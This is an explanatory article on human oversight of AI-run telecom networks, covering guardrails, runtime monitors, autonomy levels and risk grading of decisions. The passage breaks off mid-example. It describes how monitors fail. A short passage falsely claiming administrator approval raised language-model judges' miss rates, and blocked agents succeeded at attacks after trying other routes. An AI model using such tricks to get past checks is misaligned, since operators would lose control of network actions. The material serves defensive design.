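# Guardrails, fallback modes and automated escalation as human oversight of autonomous telecom networks

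## Why people cannot approve fast network decisions one by one

Software runs most telecom networks from moment to moment. It shares out radio capacity, moves phones from one mast to the next, puts equipment to sleep at night to save electricity and repairs some faults. The companies that run the networks, called operators, increasingly give these jobs to artificial intelligence. Human oversight means the arrangements through which people still determine what the network does and answer for the result. The most familiar arrangement is approval, in which the software proposes an action and takes it only after a person agrees. Approval cannot work for the fastest and most numerous decisions, so operators need substitutes.

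The basic unit of a network is the network function, a piece of software or equipment that does one job, such as sharing out radio capacity or routing calls. Many network functions work in a control loop, a repeating cycle in which software measures the network, decides and acts. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile network specifications, divides this cycle into four steps in *Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2022). Awareness is collecting and cleaning data; analysis is finding problems, tracing their causes and predicting trends; decision is choosing an adjustment; and execution is making it. An intent is a goal stated without a method, such as a coverage target for a district. Intent handling, which sits above the loop, turns the intent into detailed instructions for the loop and then checks whether the network met the goal.

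### Three speeds of radio control

The radio access network, the part that connects phones to masts, has loops at very different speeds. The clearest map of them comes from O-RAN, a design in which radio equipment and software from different makers work together through published interfaces. (The European standards body ETSI issued version 14 of the design in March 2026, as the *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).)

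The fastest loop runs inside the base station, where a scheduler decides which phone may send or receive next and on which frequencies. The scheduler must always finish in less than 10 milliseconds, according to Parallel Wireless' *An Overview of O-RAN Architecture*, while a blink takes at least 100 milliseconds.

Two versions of a platform called the RAN intelligent controller, or RIC, sit above the scheduler and host control applications. According to the survey *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), the faster version operates on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and the slower one on timescales of more than 1 second. Applications on the faster RIC are called xApps. They can influence transmit power, the division of spectrum, whether a cell is on or off, and which cell serves which user, according to *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Each xApp typically has one aim, such as saving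 energy or protecting the quality of a service. Applications on the slower RIC, called rApps, set goals for the xApps. In the *xTRUCE* design, an rApp turns a goal that the operator has typed in ordinary language into performance targets, an order of priority among them and operating rules.

All these loops run in parallel. One mistaken target from an rApp can therefore shape thousands of xApp decisions before anybody looks at it.

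Mobile networks have worked for decades without anyone approving a scheduler's choices. A conventional scheduler follows a formula that an engineer can read and test in advance, and its choices affect only the phones in its own cell for a few milliseconds. But learned models, and now language models, are moving into loops with wider effects, where nobody can tell beforehand what the software will do. Xia and colleagues tested this arrangement with commercial language models writing the xApps' proposals. Their controller has to issue a safe action every 100 milliseconds, so for services that cannot tolerate delay, it uses the latest valid proposals it has instead of waiting for a language model. A person who had to read each proposal first would also be too slow for this loop.

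### The arithmetic of approval

A hypothetical network of 10,000 cells shows the scale of the problem. A cell is the area that one set of radio equipment covers, and software makes one decision per second in each. That pace is slow, right at the boundary between the time scales of the two RICs. Suppose a person must approve every decision and needs two minutes to look at the situation, understand the proposal and answer.

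The number of reviewers at work at any moment equals the rate at which decisions arrive multiplied by the time each one takes:

10,000 decisions per second × 120 seconds = 1,200,000 reviewers

If each review takes two minutes, about 1.2 million decisions arrive in the time it takes to review one, so the network needs 1.2 million people reviewing at once to keep the queue from growing. That figure leaves out shifts, breaks and sleep. Even at ten seconds per decision, which is hardly a review, the network would need 100,000 people. If each cell ran on a 100-millisecond cycle like the one Xia and colleagues used, two-minute reviews would require 12 million people.

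The second difficulty is delay, which more reviewers cannot fix because it comes from the time one person needs to review a decision. Each decision would reach its cell two minutes late. By then, 120 further cycles would have passed, people would have walked or driven out of range, and the traffic that prompted the proposal might have gone, so the reviewer would have approved a sensible response to a situation that no longer exists.

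People can approve slower decisions one by one, but it takes a lot of work. John Saw, T-Mobile's chief technology officer, said that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Reviewing each one for two minutes would have taken 1,000 hours. A large company could pay enough people to do this, but many customers would have waited for service in the meantime. Approval is therefore impossible only for the fastest decisions. For slower ones it is expensive, though it may be well worth the money for rare and important changes.

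### What people can still do

Three roles for people tend to run together under the word "oversight".

An approver has to consent before anything happens. If the approver is asleep, the network does nothing new.

A supervisor watches the software act and has the power to stop or reverse it. Here silence has the opposite effect: if the supervisor is asleep, everything goes ahead. Engineers often describe the two roles as being "in the loop" and "on the loop", and a TM Forum working paper presents the move from one to the other as the purpose of autonomous networks. (TM Forum is an industry association of operators and their suppliers.)

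A rule-setter decides the goals and limits before the software acts. Afterwards, the same person or a colleague handles the exceptions that the software could not resolve. A rule-setter may never see an ordinary decision.

The operations staff of one control centre can combine the roles. They might approve a major software upgrade, supervise an energy-saving xApp, and have a standing rule that no cell covering a hospital may enter sleep mode. The distinction between the roles also matters legally because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

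Supervision is the role that sounds most reassuring, and it rests on a condition that a diagram with a person "on the loop" can easily hide. Call the intervention window the time between the first sign of a bad action and the moment when its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. A supervisor is useful only if

time to detect + time to alert + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

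Suppose the energy-saving xApp in the 10,000-cell network starts switching off cells that people need. The numbers are again invented. The network reports its measurements once a minute, so detection may take 60 seconds. The alarm takes 10 seconds to reach a screen. Operations staff need five minutes to work out that the xApp, rather than a power cut or broken cable, caused the trouble. They take a minute to choose a response and 30 seconds to carry it out. The total is 7 minutes and 40 seconds, during which the software across the network makes another 4.6 million decisions.

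Whether a supervisor can respond quickly enough depends on the harm. If the problem is slow downloads in a suburb, the supervisor may have half an hour to step in and limit the disruption. If someone there is trying to call an ambulance, the chance to prevent harm may pass within seconds, and the supervisor can only investigate afterwards.

The speed of a control loop and the time a person has to intervene before it does lasting damage are separate quantities. A loop that runs ten times a second can go wrong gradually over hours, leaving time for a person to catch it, while a decision that the software makes once a day can do irreversible damage at once. The speed and number of decisions determine whether a person can approve each one, but supervision depends on the time available to intervene. Knowing that a loop is fast is therefore not enough to tell an operator whether a person could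 usefully watch it.

The condition must also hold during an outage. The time staff need to understand the problem is the largest item in the example, and it varies the most. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes operators whose equipment produces more alarms in a day than control room staff can meaningfully read. A serious fault also tends to set off many alarms together. A problem that takes five minutes to understand on a quiet afternoon could take an hour during an outage, when there is the least time to act.

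### The autonomy levels

The industry uses a scale from 0 to 5 to measure how far a network has moved away from human approval. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sets out who performs each kind of task at each level, and 3GPP's standard divides the tasks in the same way.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
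| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

At Level 1, the software carries out a single repetitive task people have configured. At Level 2, it can run a closed loop for particular equipment under fixed rules. At Level 3, it adjusts to changing conditions within some parts of the network, under policies people can reprogram. Level 4 covers more complicated situations across several parts of the network and adds prediction and continuous learning. Level 5 covers every service and the whole life of the network.

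People share decisions with the system at Level 3. At Level 4 the system makes them, and people no longer approve them in the ordinary course of operations. According to TM Forum, networks up to Level 3 work from policies, whereas at Level 4 AI generates the rules with which the network optimises itself. Under the 3GPP standard, people at Level 3 of network optimisation still write the instructions for the loop and judge whether the network has met its goal. At Level 4 the system does both, guided by information that people may have defined in advance about how to translate and evaluate goals. People therefore set goals for software that writes its own working rules and performs the first check on its own results.

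As a safeguard, the standard gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority when they conflict with system-generated ones, at every level including the fifth. But this rule does not give people time to object, and in a 100-millisecond loop the system will usually have acted before anyone disagrees.

TM Forum's table also has a row showing where each level applies. Level 5 covers "all scenarios" and Level 4 only "select scenarios". A scenario is one kind of operational work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News observes that press releases rarely mention this row. An operator that announces Level 4 has usually shown that one defined job reaches it.

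In June 2026, for example, the Australian broadband company NBN Co and the equipment maker Ericsson obtained a Level 4 validation for a single task, dealing with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and devises and carries out a fix, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The process includes an automatic return to the previous state. Oversight depends on what falls outside the standard flow, how often that happens and who is on duty when it does, and a validation score does not include this information.

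Under TM Forum's target for Level 4 fault management, the system processes at least 90 per cent of case types automatically, but people still review certain repairs that it could make remotely.

### How far operators had got by late 2026

Fierce Network, reporting on TM Forum's March 2026 study *Assessing CSPs progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks*, said the association presented 37 certifications for progress towards Level 4 in November 2025. The association's announcement at the time, in TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025), instead gives 35 certificates for 21 operator networks, and 48 since the scheme began in June 2025. The scheme recognises Levels 2, 3 and 4, and each certificate covers a selected scenario, so neither 35 nor 37 is the number of networks running at Level 4.

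The scores also vary. The Thai operator True received 4.0, the joint highest score in the world at that point, both for managing the quality of individual services and for saving energy in the radio network. The energy system is a real counterpart to the invented xApp above. According to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*, it cuts power to unused base stations and reactivates them when demand returns. Other results from the same round were lower. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* cites 3.8 and 3.6 for the Thai operator AIS in two kinds of fault management and 3.6 for Saudi Arabia's STC.

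Validations continued through 2026. Telecoms Tech News cites a June update from TM Forum with 40 awards to 17 operators. In November, the association granted more than 35 at its Innovate Asia event, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). The Malaysian network company DNB, with Ericsson, had just obtained Level 4 for managing radio faults, as TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reported. The published counts do not add up to a single running total. TM Forum's leaders said at the event that Asian operators set the pace, Poulos (2026) reports in *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco*.

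Networks as a whole are far less autonomous than their best scenarios. TM Forum's March 2026 study put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent said that their company worked at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Bain, using operators' assessments on TM Forum's scale, puts most of them at Level 1 to 2 when every part of the network is included. Fierce Network quotes a finding by the consultancy Accenture that 79 per cent were at Level 0 or 1, and that only 22 per cent expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. TM Forum's higher figure for the same date, 81 per cent, covers those aiming for Level 4 rather than those expecting to reach it.

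These figures are all rough. TM Forum found its evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it. Operators also choose which scenarios to assess. About 55 per cent of the assessments that Bain examined concerned fault management, where automation is easiest to justify, so the average of 3.7 for tested scenarios in 2025 probably describes the better parts of the better networks. The three estimates for whole networks differ by a level or two, but all put the typical operator well below Level 4.

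Bain's lowest score, an average of 1.9 for network change management, may be the most telling one for oversight. Change management covers alterations to equipment and configuration, from setting up a service to upgrading the network, and a score of 1.9 on TM Forum's scale means people still make the decisions. Bain attributes the low score to old and fragmented support systems, so keeping people in charge is hardly a deliberate choice, but for now people still approve much of the slower work.

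Language-model agents mostly do not yet act alone either. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes operators using them to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with the longer-term ambition of letting them act without human intervention. The research firm TeckNexus, cited by Telecoms Tech News, found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

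However, fewer people may be available for that work. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its control centres cut its back-office maintenance labour by more than 30 per cent. Some operators estimate that they could resolve 95 per cent of fault reports with no person involved, which would leave the remaining staff with the faults that the software could not handle.

Four mechanisms can provide oversight where people cannot approve each decision. A guardrail is a rule, enforced by software outside the AI, that blocks, changes or holds an action before it takes effect. Monitoring uses telemetry, the measurements that the network continuously reports about itself, to reveal a bad action while there is still time to intervene. A fallback mode is the simpler behaviour that a network function adopts when its AI stops or fails, or when the operator no longer trusts the AI. Automated escalation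 passes a decision to a slower, better-informed level of control, and finally to a person.

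## Hard limits that block or correct an unsafe action

A guardrail for a fast control loop must finish within one cycle of the loop, without human involvement. The AI proposes an action, such as a new division of radio capacity, and the guardrail, which is software outside the AI, checks it against a set of limits. If the action is within the limits, it goes to the network unchanged. Otherwise the guardrail either replaces it with a permitted action or refuses it, which usually leaves the previous settings in force. People set the limits and can review the guardrail's changes afterwards.

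Refusing an unsafe action is simple, but it leaves the current settings in place, and in a radio network, settings that suited the traffic a second ago may now leave a service short of resources. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) models this in a simulated network divided into slices, which are shares of the network each reserved for one kind of service. When a slice is at risk in the simulation, leaving its configuration unchanged makes its service worse. A guardrail can avoid this problem by replacing a bad proposal, as long as it can find a better one.

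### The nearest permitted action

Engineers call the standard method of correction projection. The guardrail looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the AI proposed:

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² over all a′, subject to Cᵢ(s, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every limit i

Here a is the proposed action, a′ is the action the network will carry out, and s is the network's current state. Cᵢ is the predicted value of a quantity that the operator limits, such as the delay for users of slice i, and ωᵢ is the maximum allowed. The squared distance ‖a′ − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two actions. The half simplifies the algebra without changing the answer. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses this formula to divide capacity among slices. It chooses the nearest action because the AI picked its proposal for efficiency, and a small correction should keep most of that benefit.

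Suppose a cell has 100 radio blocks, its units of capacity, to divide among three slices. The AI proposes (20, 60, 20), but the operator has guaranteed the first slice 30. The guardrail therefore has to take a total of ten blocks from the other two slices. Taking all ten from the third gives (30, 60, 10), for which half the squared distance from the proposal is ½(10² + 0² + 10²) = 100. Taking five from each gives (30, 55, 15) and ½(10² + 5² + 5²) = 75. The cell uses this second division because no other that meets the guarantee is closer to the proposal.

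The nearest division that meets the guardrail's limits can still be a bad one. If the third slice carries emergency calls and needs 17 blocks, (30, 55, 15) is a bad correction, and the guardrail will keep making it until somebody adds that need as a limit. The operator can't safely add the limit in a second guardrail that runs after the first, because the nearest division to (30, 55, 15) that gives the third slice 17 blocks is (29, 54, 17), which breaks the first slice's guarantee again. A single check has to apply both limits together, which gives (30, 53, 17).

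The guardrail should also log both the action the AI proposed and the action that was executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guard that finds a low-delay slice running at 7.8 milliseconds against a limit of 6, and changes the allocation even though total throughput may fall. It recommends logging both actions and training the AI on the consequences of the executed one. Without both records, the AI could learn to associate a bad proposal with the good result of its correction.

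The two logs also matter for oversight. In a simulation of 150,000 decisions by Eftekhari and colleagues, the AI proposed a prohibited action 16.79 per cent of the time, and an arbiter outside the AI blocked all of these actions. Anyone who saw only the executed actions would have thought the AI had learned the rules. The arbiter changed 22.61 per cent of proposals in total, because it can also override a permitted proposal when another action scores sufficiently better.

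Eftekhari and colleagues attribute the zero to the arbiter but do not treat this kind of filtering as a safety certificate. They also tested a fixed rule in place of the learned controller. The rule restored service within ten steps in 97.57 per cent of cases, compared with 90.56 per cent for the full AI system. It benefited from matching the simulation's own model, so it might do less well in a real network. An operator could still reasonably ask for this comparison before building guardrails for an AI controller.

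### Limits that depend on a prediction

Software can count exactly how many resource blocks an action would use before the network carries it out, but it can measure the resulting delay only afterwards. SafeSlice therefore uses a second learned model, separate from the controller, to predict the delay a proposed action would cause.

Nagib and colleagues simulated one base station carrying video, voice calls and virtual-reality games, using traffic recorded from two real games. The controller redivided capacity every 100 milliseconds. At each step, the delay model predicted the delay from the mix of traffic, the proposed division and the last measured delay. If the predicted delay was above the limit, the guardrail listed every division with an acceptable prediction and chose the one closest to the proposal. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do if that list is empty.

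Nagib and colleagues trained the controllers with a 10-millisecond delay limit for the games, then tested them in four situations that combined familiar or new traffic with either the same limit or a tighter one of 5 milliseconds. They compared SafeSlice mainly with two other methods. A2C, a common learning method, was trained with the same penalty for delay but had no guardrail. SAC-Lagrangian treated the delay limit as a constraint to learn. They also ran SafeSlice with a perfect predictor in place of the learned one.

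In the most favourable comparison for each measure, SafeSlice cut instantaneous violations (steps at which delay exceeded the limit) by 93.24 per cent, average delay by 83.23 per cent and capacity use by 22.13 per cent. The unguarded A2C controller used the least capacity but broke the long-run delay limit in all four situations, so penalising delay in training was not enough to enforce it. SAC-Lagrangian kept violations low only when conditions resembled those in its training.

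Even in the best comparison, SafeSlice had about seven violations for every hundred by its competitor. A limit on block counts would have left none. Nagib and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may explain the remaining violations. The model's typical error was 4.42 on a scale of delays from 0 to 50, nearly as large as the 5-millisecond limit itself, and SafeSlice did worse when the limit changed. However, the version with the perfect predictor performed very similarly. Some of the remaining violations probably happened when the base station was so overloaded that no division would have met the limit.

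A live network would test the delay model harder than a simulation built from the same kinds of traffic. *SlicePlanner* (2026) warns that models trained on examples may perform worse when the live network differs from their training data. *inRAN* (2026) notes that limits that have to hold with a given probability are hard to satisfy when the performance estimate is inaccurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed and aggregated measurements among the conditions that practical controllers must handle.

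An operator can add a safety margin, but it uses capacity. A margin equal to SafeSlice's typical error would reduce a 10-millisecond limit to 5.58 milliseconds and a 5-millisecond limit to 0.58 milliseconds, which few divisions of capacity could meet. That error is an average over the whole scale and may be smaller near the limit, in which case a smaller margin would do. With or without a margin, this kind of guardrail is one learned system checking another. It makes violations rarer, but how much rarer depends on how well the model fits the network at the time.

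### One arbiter for several xApps

SafeSlice guards a single controller. A radio network may run several controllers, or xApps, from different makers, and these can work against each other. For example, one may raise power to speed up a service while another lowers it to save energy. Xia and colleagues designed xTRUCE, an arbiter inside the faster RIC, to handle such conflicts. Its xApps may submit only performance targets, such as 3 megabits per second for a particular user, and not control actions. A gateway rejects any target that is malformed, expired or outside the xApp's remit. The arbiter then works out the control action itself from the remaining targets, without assuming anything about their quality.

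The arbiter works under three layers of constraints. The first layer holds physical limits. A cell cannot exceed its power budget or allocate more than all of a radio block. The second holds the operator's rules. In the test network, these guaranteed protected users a minimum data rate. They also capped how far power and capacity shares could move from one cycle to the next, and how many cells could switch on or off and how many users could change cell at each slower reconfiguration. No xApp can loosen either of these layers. The third layer holds the xApps' targets, which the arbiter may miss if necessary.

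The arbiter decides which targets to miss in two stages. The first deals with the targets marked as hard, which the operator has sorted into priority classes. For each class ℓ, the arbiter adds up the squared shortfalls:

V_ℓ = Σ β ξ²

where ξ is the amount by which an action misses a target and β is the weight that the operator gives it. The arbiter makes V₁ as small as the two rigid layers allow, holds it there, then minimises V₂, and so on down the list. Apart from a tiny numerical tolerance, no benefit to a lower class can justify a loss to a higher one. Squaring spreads the pain within a class. Two users who each miss their target by 2 megabits add 8 to the total, while one user who misses by 4 adds 16.

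Several actions often tie after this stage, so the second stage picks the one that comes closest to the soft targets and changes least from the previous cycle.

This calculation sometimes takes too long, so xTRUCE always has another action to send. If the full result is late or has not passed a check against the rigid limits, the arbiter tries three alternatives in a fixed order. The first is the best action it has already verified while comparing cell configurations, which it does only in the slower cycles. The second is the previous action, if a check shows that it still satisfies the limits. The third is a baseline that keeps the cells as they are and uses the least power that satisfies the limits. The same arbiter stays in charge throughout, unlike in a fallback mode that switches to a simpler controller.

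#### What happened in the tests

Xia and colleagues first tested safety in a simulation of four cells and 20 users, three of whom were guaranteed 2 megabits per second. They used scripted xApps in place of language models and corrupted the xApps' proposals by increasing amounts to imitate hallucination. They compared xTRUCE with a scheme that turned the most demanding targets directly into actions, and with another, called clipping, that scaled those actions down until they were physically possible.

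| | Cycles that broke a physical limit | Cycles that broke the guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

The clipping row shows that a guardrail can block every physically impossible action and still leave protected users without their guaranteed rate. This happened in most cycles because clipping scaled actions without accounting for which users were protected. Clipping did worse on this measure than the direct scheme, but the comparison unfairly favoured the direct scheme because many of its actions were impossible for a real base station.

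The priority rule made little difference to protected users. With the rule in place, as the researchers raised ordinary users' demands to 24 megabits per second, xTRUCE kept the shortfall of protected users near zero and let ordinary users fall short by up to 21.7 megabits per second. When the researchers gave all targets equal priority, protected users missed their target of 3 megabits per second by only about 0.1. The hard guarantee of 2 megabits per second applied in both cases.

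A different test checked whether the live language models would give up impossible demands. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra set the targets for service quality and Claude Sonnet 5 set those for energy. Claude first asked for a cap of 50 watts per cell, which is what an active cell in this simulation consumes before it transmits anything. After each of 16 rounds, xTRUCE returned a certificate showing which targets it had missed, by how much, and which limits had prevented it from meeting them. ChatGPT reached an achievable target after one round and Claude within three. Across all rounds, ChatGPT's targets went unmet 24 per cent of the time and Claude's 29 per cent. When the models learned only whether they had succeeded, the figures were 79 and 82 per cent, and with no feedback they were 99 and 96 per cent.

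The certificate can also go to people. The operator can respond by changing the priorities or, in exceptional cases, the rules in the second layer, which only the operator can change. The certificate gives the operator something concrete to act on, at a pace a person can manage.

Finally, Xia and colleagues ran xTRUCE over the air with one indoor cell, four commercial 5G devices and a 100-millisecond cycle. The xApps were again scripted, and the arbiter controlled only block allocation, not power. The calculation took a median of 13.3 milliseconds. It missed the deadline in 58 of 540 cycles (10.7 per cent) and finished on time without a verified result in another 33. In all 91 of these cycles, about one in six, the arbiter sent another verified action. No action broke a limit, even when the proposals were heavily corrupted. Under the same conditions, of the physically possible actions that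 clipping produced, up to 9.4 per cent broke the guaranteed rate.

#### What the guarantee covers

Xia and colleagues call xTRUCE provably safe, and their proof correctly shows that every action the arbiter sends satisfies the two rigid layers, whatever the xApps request. But those layers contain only the limits that someone has modelled. If the operator forgets to put a hospital's phones on the protected list, xTRUCE can leave them with too little capacity and still pass every check.

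The proof also assumes that every cycle has an action that satisfies all the limits. In bad radio conditions there may be none, because no permitted power level can deliver the guaranteed rate. Xia and colleagues left such cases out of their simulations, so the perfect score applies only to networks in which the guarantee was achievable. People most need the network to behave well in the excluded cases, and an operator would still need to decide what the arbiter should do in them.

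The model also simplifies the radio environment by assuming that interference stays at the level measured in the previous cycle. The calculation gets slower as the network grows. In a simulation with six cells and 30 users, the full result was ready in only 71 per cent of the one-second cycles. A national network would need many arbiters, whose cells would interfere with one another, and nobody has yet tested xTRUCE in that setting.

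### What a runtime check can enforce in principle

There are rules that no guardrail can enforce, however good its model. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. "Never put the hospital's cell to sleep" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by stopping the command that would break it.

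A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every cell that goes to sleep must eventually wake up". However long a cell has slept, it may still wake, so the monitor can never determine that the rule has been broken. If the rule instead requires a cell to wake within an hour, the monitor can detect when the hour has passed, but it can't stop time from passing. Schneider concluded that monitors cannot enforce real-time availability, meaning a promise that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds.

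*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing them. Another requires the system to deliver within three time units of every request. No monitor can enforce this policy, because the system violates it when time passes without a delivery, and a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

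Much of what the public wants from a telephone network is a result, such as an emergency call connecting within five seconds. A guardrail cannot guarantee that result, although it can prevent the network from taking the last reserved blocks away from emergency calls.

xTRUCE's guaranteed data rate may look like a counterexample, since it promises a service. In fact the arbiter translates the promise into a rule about actions, permitting only those allocations that its radio model predicts will deliver 2 megabits per second. If a lorry parks in front of the antenna, the rate can drop without the arbiter having permitted anything that it should have refused.

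Schneider also noted that a monitor works only if it can stop the program, it can observe every relevant action, and the program cannot tamper with it. The second requirement is hard to meet in a network, because whoever writes a rule has to find every action that could have the same effect as the one it forbids. For example, a rule against putting a cell to sleep does nothing if an xApp can instead cut the cell's power to almost nothing or move all its users elsewhere.

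Monitors can track past actions, which can help prevent harm that builds up through small permitted steps. In xTRUCE's over-the-air test, a user's share of a radio block could change by no more than a quarter per cycle. At ten cycles a second, a user could still go from a full share to nothing in 0.4 seconds without breaching that rule. A limit on the running total, such as the number of cells asleep at once, prevents this kind of build-up. Ray (2026) proved in *What Can Be Enforced?* that software can determine whether rule sets made of simple caps and quotas can ever take effect. No general method can do this for sufficiently expressive rule languages.

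### Irreversible actions and fallible checks

Ray mainly studies AI agents that use tools, for instance to send email or transfer money, and whose actions often cannot be undone. Ray concludes that if a check must stop every violation and leave all compliant behaviour untouched, here too it can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose violations it can recognise in time. Such a check cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment might interfere with a compliant sequence.

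A mechanism that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives avoids the dilemma. Operators can do something similar with slow changes by preparing a new configuration and waiting for the go-ahead before applying it. This doesn't work in a loop with a 100-millisecond cycle, because there is no time to hold an action.

Ray also proved that letting the check substitute another action, as in projection, does not extend the range of rules it can enforce. The same holds for handing a blocked action to a person, provided the person always returns a safe action. Ray makes no claim about people who err. Substitution can still make interventions less disruptive, because the system gets a usable action instead of a refusal.

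This section has so far treated the check as infallible, which is fair when it counts resource blocks but not when it has to predict delay, as in SafeSlice, or rely on a validator's judgement or a risk score. Such a check can let bad actions through or block good ones. Once it makes the best possible use of the information it has, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. At one extreme, a check that blocks every action lets no bad ones through, a degenerate solution Schneider had also pointed out. A telecom operator using such a check could never change its network's configuration.

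Speed makes small error rates matter. If each decision is a violation with probability q, and the check misses a violation with probability β, then the chance of at least one miss in H independent decisions is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

A control loop that runs ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe and the check misses one in a thousand of those, the chance that a single controller carries out at least one unsafe action is about 58 per cent per day. Real errors tend to cluster, since an unusual situation that leads the check to miss an unsafe proposal will probably do so again in the next cycle. Fewer days would then have misses, but those days would have more of them.

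Ray's experiments show that keeping misses down can mean blocking many harmless requests. When Ray set thresholds for 23 language-model judges to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, every judge blocked everything. This was partly because the sample contained only 35 violations, and half of that number is too few to support a 5 per cent limit for any judge. But at a looser limit of 10 per cent, the judge that Ray examined most closely still blocked 78 per cent of harmless requests. Unlike a numerical limit, a judge that reads text can also be misled by what the text claims. Inserting one short passage claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

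Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks in which attackers tried to misuse it. Without a check, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict check reduced that to 4, but it intervened in 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient check intervened in 12 per cent and let 30 attacks through. When Ray compared 389 of the tasks with and without the checks, 5 attacks that had failed without a check succeeded with the strict one, and 22 succeeded with the lenient one, after the agent was blocked and tried something else.

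A network controller that keeps learning in service could respond to its guardrail in a similar way, and records of its behavior from before the guardrail existed would not show this. An operator has to test the controller with the guardrail switched on, while the controller is free to adapt to it.

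## Grading decisions by risk before they are carried out

A guardrail in a loop that runs every 100 milliseconds has time for little more than a calculation. Most rApp decisions, and almost all changes to the configuration of routers and base stations, can wait seconds or minutes. In that time the operator's software can check the decision with a second model, try the change on a simulated copy of the network, or call a person.

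It can't do all of this for every decision, because thorough checks use a lot of computing. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, who work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, assume for illustration that a dense national network makes about a million configuration decisions a day. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, describe a simulation check that takes six to seven minutes. Putting every decision through a check of that length would mean

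1,000,000 decisions × 6.5 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 4,500 checks running at once

An autonomous network can save time by grading each decision according to the harm it could do and using slow checks only for the dangerous ones. But a dangerous decision that gets a low grade also gets a weak check, so an error in the grading can do as much damage as an error in the check.

### Ericsson's Guard Rail Validation

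In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, Sharma (2026), who works for the equipment maker Ericsson, describes a grading scheme in enough detail to work through by hand. The scheme is a design that nobody has tested empirically, and Sharma states that its speed and the distribution of its grades still need to be measured on live traffic.

Sharma starts from a gap in current standards, which let an operator switch off an AI function but include no step for stopping a single bad decision. Under the proposal, the operator's management system intercepts every AI output that would change the network. It scores the output on six dimensions and adds up the weighted scores, to a maximum of 21.

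| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1, one element | 4, whole network | 1 |
| Type of action | 0, reading data | 4, shutdown | 1 |
| Service affected | 1, simple connected devices | 4, emergency services | 1.5 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0, advisory | 2, autonomous | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0, immediate | 2, irreversible | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0, normal | 2, contradictory actions or a burst from many agents | 1.5 |

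The total determines the check:

| Total | Level | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Low | None; the system logs the action and lets it proceed |
| 5 to below 9 | Medium | Comparison with fixed limits, such as a range for transmit power |
| 9 to below 13 | High | One independent validator |
| 13 or more | Critical | Three validators, of which two must agree, or all three if the action affects emergency services |

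A validator may be another AI model or a set of rules. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". At the high risk level, "disagree" blocks the action. If the validator returns "uncertain" or doesn't respond in time, the operator's policy determines whether the system delays the action, reduces its scope or escalates it.

Requests that only read data always get the lowest grade. The management system looks up the type of action in the network's own data model instead of using the agent's description, so a compromised agent can't pass off a shutdown as a read request.

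With the default weights, the smallest change that a fully autonomous agent can make scores 5.5, so every change it makes is at least compared with fixed limits. Switching off one ordinary mobile broadband cell scores 1 + 3 + 1.5×2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, so a validator would have to judge every such switch-off, although Sharma expects routine energy saving to proceed unimpeded.

Only the slower RIC has time for all four levels. On the faster RIC, the system compares actions with fixed limits, sends anything outside them to the slower RIC, and looks for suspicious patterns after the action has run. Sharma gives 0 to 46 dBm, or roughly a thousandth of a watt to 40 watts, as an example of a permitted power range. Checking against that range alone would let an xApp cut a cell's power to almost nothing.

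### One point from the top level

Sharma's worked example is an energy-saving rApp that finds a cell with no traffic and proposes to switch it off. No other cell in the area carries emergency calls. The score is

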